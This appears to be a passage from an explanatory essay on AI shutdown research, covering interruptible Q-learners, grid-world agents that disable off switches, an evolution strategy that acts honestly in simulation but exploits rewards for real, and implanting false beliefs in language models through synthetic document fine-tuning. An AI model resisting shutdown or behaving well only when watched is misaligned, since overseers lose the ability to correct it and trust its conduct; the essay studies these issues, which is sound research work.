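Their proof also needs the button to fail sometimes. If the operator stopped the robot every time it rained, the robot would never learn what carrying a box in the rain is worth. Armstrong's random device on the wire has to fail occasionally for a similar reason. The button's failure rate can shrink as the robot learns, but only slowly. Under one schedule they prove sufficient, the rate can fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has visited a situation, so one press in 100 would still fail after 10,000 visits.

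### What a Q-learner believes about interruptions

A Q-learner's table does not store the probability of an interruption. The Q-learner is therefore not indifferent in Armstrong's sense, because it has no accurate estimate of that probability to disregard in its utility function, and no compensation term.

"Misinformed" doesn't quite describe a Q-learner either. Like Holtman's planner, it can be interrupted a thousand times without observing anything that contradicts what it has learned, because it records each interruption as a stop that earned no reward.

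Yudkowsky describes a Q-learner as unable to conceive of being interrupted, and he doubts that a more general intelligence would have this limitation. For the plain algorithm, this is the best of the three descriptions. The Q-learner's update rule falsely assumes that it will always take the best action next, and no evidence can change that assumption. The resulting values are still wrong as forecasts. If the dispatcher relied on them, he would expect a reward of 1 for each trip outside, twice the real average.

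Whether a learning algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether the imposed action enters its calculation of future value. Orseau and Armstrong suggested that it might depend on whether the algorithm is *off-policy*, like Q-learning, which can learn about one way of behaving while following another, or *on-policy*, like Sarsa, which learns about the behavior it follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a counterexample, Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa and ignores interruptions even though it is on-policy.

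They trained four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. The fourth algorithm was an *evolution strategy*, which tries whole policies and favors those that earn the most reward.

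| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. In both worlds, something changes the agent's actions after it has chosen them, and each algorithm either allows for this in both or in neither. An agent that ignores its off switch also fails to protect itself from damage, much as Bob refused his detour. Designers can solve the whisky problem by recording the action the agent chose instead of the altered one. The whisky's effect then counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. As with Armstrong's method, someone has to specify which event the agent should disregard.

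Another of their experiments closely resembles Armstrong's story of the observer and the detonator. An agent can do a task in a simulation or for real, either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The real task gives a reward of 2 if done honestly and 3 with the exploit. But if the agent's policy would use the exploit in the simulation, a supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit it, and ten million steps of training did not change this. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and use the exploit in reality.

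Langlois and Everitt write that the two algorithms that kept getting caught are arguably preferable, because they show the overseer that the reward is faulty. Armstrong had hoped that an agent that knew about its explosives and didn't mind them would misbehave just as openly. The two algorithms did so without any estimate of the chance of getting caught.

These results don't carry over directly to language models. Developers commonly use *policy gradient* methods on these models, which make behavior that earned more reward more likely. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that Orseau and Armstrong's approach doesn't work with such methods. In a 2017 experiment they cite, a learner related to Q-learning allowed shutdown, while a policy gradient learner came to resist it. They add that even a suitable algorithm only ensures that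 training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still learn to avoid it by generalizing badly from something else.

### Training agents to choose run lengths at random

Thornley and colleagues tested a method for training agents to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, as Thornley proposes. The agents move around a grid collecting coins. In the main example, a run lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can collect in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. Ordinary training teaches the agent to press the button and take the coin worth 3.

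To remove this preference, they group the runs into series of 64 and reduce the reward for whichever length the agent has already chosen more often. They first divide each coin's value by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. They then multiply the result by

0.9^(earlier runs of this length − earlier runs of any length ÷ number of possible lengths).

Suppose an agent has made seven long runs and three short ones. The best coin in another long run would earn 0.9², or 0.81, and the best coin in another short run would earn 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between long and short runs. Its best policy is to choose either length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

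They trained ten agents this way and ten with an ordinary reward. Their neutrality score runs from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for one that chooses each length half the time. The specially trained agents averaged 0.995. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, about what an agent would score by choosing the same length 97% of the time. The specially trained agents collected slightly less of the value available in the lengths they chose (90.0%, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary agents) and learned about as quickly.

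The developers of a more advanced agent might not know how much it could earn in a run of each length, so the team also tested unequal rewards without correcting for them. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, or a tenth as much. A score of 0.5 means choosing the less common length about 11% of the time.

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behavior: an agent has no preference between two runs if it chooses between them at random. On that definition, the experiment comes close to showing directly that these agents have no preference between run lengths. But operators of a shutdown button need agents that won't give anything up to make a long run more likely. The experiment doesn't show this, because the button in the grid always works, so the agents never chose between different chances of a long run. Inferring neutrality about such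 chances from random choice depends on an argument that its proponents call somewhat speculative.

The experiment provides even less evidence about beliefs. Each agent is a table of the chances of moving in each direction from each situation. The agents respond to the length of the run by going for the larger coin after pressing the button and the smaller one otherwise. An agent that acted as if every run lasted four moves would not do this. But a table can produce this behavior without containing any prediction of when the run will end. Thornley's claim that his agents can have accurate beliefs about shutdown needs a test on a system that makes forecasts, such as a language model.

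### Implanting a false belief in a language model

Among language models, the closest match to Armstrong's misinformed agent is a model trained by *synthetic document fine-tuning*. Researchers have one model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then continue training another model on them. They can then check whether false beliefs distort an AI's other beliefs and whether the AI discovers that they are false, two worries that Armstrong raised and Thornley shares.

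Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether this claim affected related tasks, they had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

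The implanted claims spread to other topics. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern for political opinions, which had less effect on questions further from the training material but still influenced the model's behavior on other tasks.

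The researchers wanted this spread because they were trying to create beliefs that work like real ones. For shutdown, the spread is what Armstrong feared. The documents describe a whole world in which the claim is true, including reasons for it. If they described a stop signal that never gets through because the company didn't finish the wiring, a model might also infer that the company's fire alarms don't work. Armstrong's random device would be a safer subject for the documents.

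The implanted beliefs also survived most challenges. When Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, the beliefs weakened only slightly. They also mostly held up through four rounds of argument with a second model. In a separate test on a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning made almost no difference.

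Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less durable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. A language model was probably trained on many accounts of people switching computers off, so the claim that nobody can switch it off may also be less durable.

When a false claim is plausible, then, a model seems less likely to discover that it is false than Armstrong feared. But the misinformed agent must assign exactly zero probability to the stop signal working, and these experiments measure only how often a model's answers fit the false claim. A model that acted on the claim in nine conversations out of ten would still plan for a working stop signal in the tenth.

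Training on a false claim can have side effects too. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional. The models that had each learned one false claim from synthetic documents became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Their scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics tests hardly changed, so standard capability tests would miss the damage.

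Sutradhar and Roger mainly tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its instructions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim between the markers before each document, and then tested it on new claims. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training claims and 86% with 10,000. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but did so without mentioning the instructions at most 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief came from following the markers.

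That result suggests an explanation that doesn't arise for Armstrong's agents. A language model that acts as if its shutdown will fail may be going along with what someone told it, without believing it or being indifferent to shutdown. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern about implanted beliefs in general, and argues that checking whether a model holds one is much the same problem as checking any other belief. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their models believed what they were told about their own situation, since behavior alone could not show this. The same limit applies to what a model is told about its own shutdown.

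### Which tests would work on a language model

None of these experiments compares an indifferent system with a misinformed one. Researchers could try this with two copies of one model. They would train the first on documents containing the false claim that a random device blocks every stop signal. They would tell the second that the device sometimes lets the signal through, then train it with rewards on tasks where this happens. The second copy would get the same fixed reward whenever the device was set to let a signal through.

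The second copy is harder to make. Rewards depend on behavior, and before a shutdown a false belief and a flat utility lead to the same choices. Reward training could therefore produce the right behavior by weakening the model's true belief, and the researchers could not tell from the rewards. They would have to check the belief separately, before and after training.

Several of the tests described earlier would suit this purpose:

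- *Unrewarded forecasts.* The researchers ask each copy how many lorries the warehouse will need after a stop signal, without mentioning the device. The estimates that Slocum and colleagues asked for already work like this.
- *Related beliefs.* They ask about a second device from the same factory. The post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* takes a similar approach, asking whether training a model on the discovery of a new planet also changes its confidence that astronomy textbooks will need updating.
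- *News of the event.* They show each copy a log in which the signal got through, then give it a task that depends on this. They can do so without really switching anything off. For this test, the second copy would need a compensation term in place of the fixed reward, because a flat utility would leave it with no reason to respond to the news.

Bets on the shutdown would be as uninformative here as they were for the warehouse agent.

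Researchers can also use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. A probe may be able to separate the two even if the model doesn't disbelieve the falsehoods. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the stricter probe may have detected that difference. These probes also measure only beliefs, so a researcher who confirmed that the second copy expects its shutdown would still have to infer what it wants from its behavior.

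The easiest test is to ask the model whether it expects a shutdown to succeed, but its answer is weak evidence of what it believes, because training also shapes what a model says about itself. Before any special training, Sutradhar and Roger's model almost always mentioned the source of a false claim when it acted on one. Sutradhar and Roger then used rewards to discourage such remarks, and they acknowledge that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without increasing its belief in the claim.

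A model may say its shutdown will fail because it believes this, because it is following instructions, or because it has learned that this answer earns a reward. If it says its shutdown will succeed, it may only be repeating its developer's documentation. Its answer can also depend on how someone asks the question. For example, the model with the false law of gravity would have seemed misinformed if someone gave it a physics problem, but well informed if they asked it to check a textbook.
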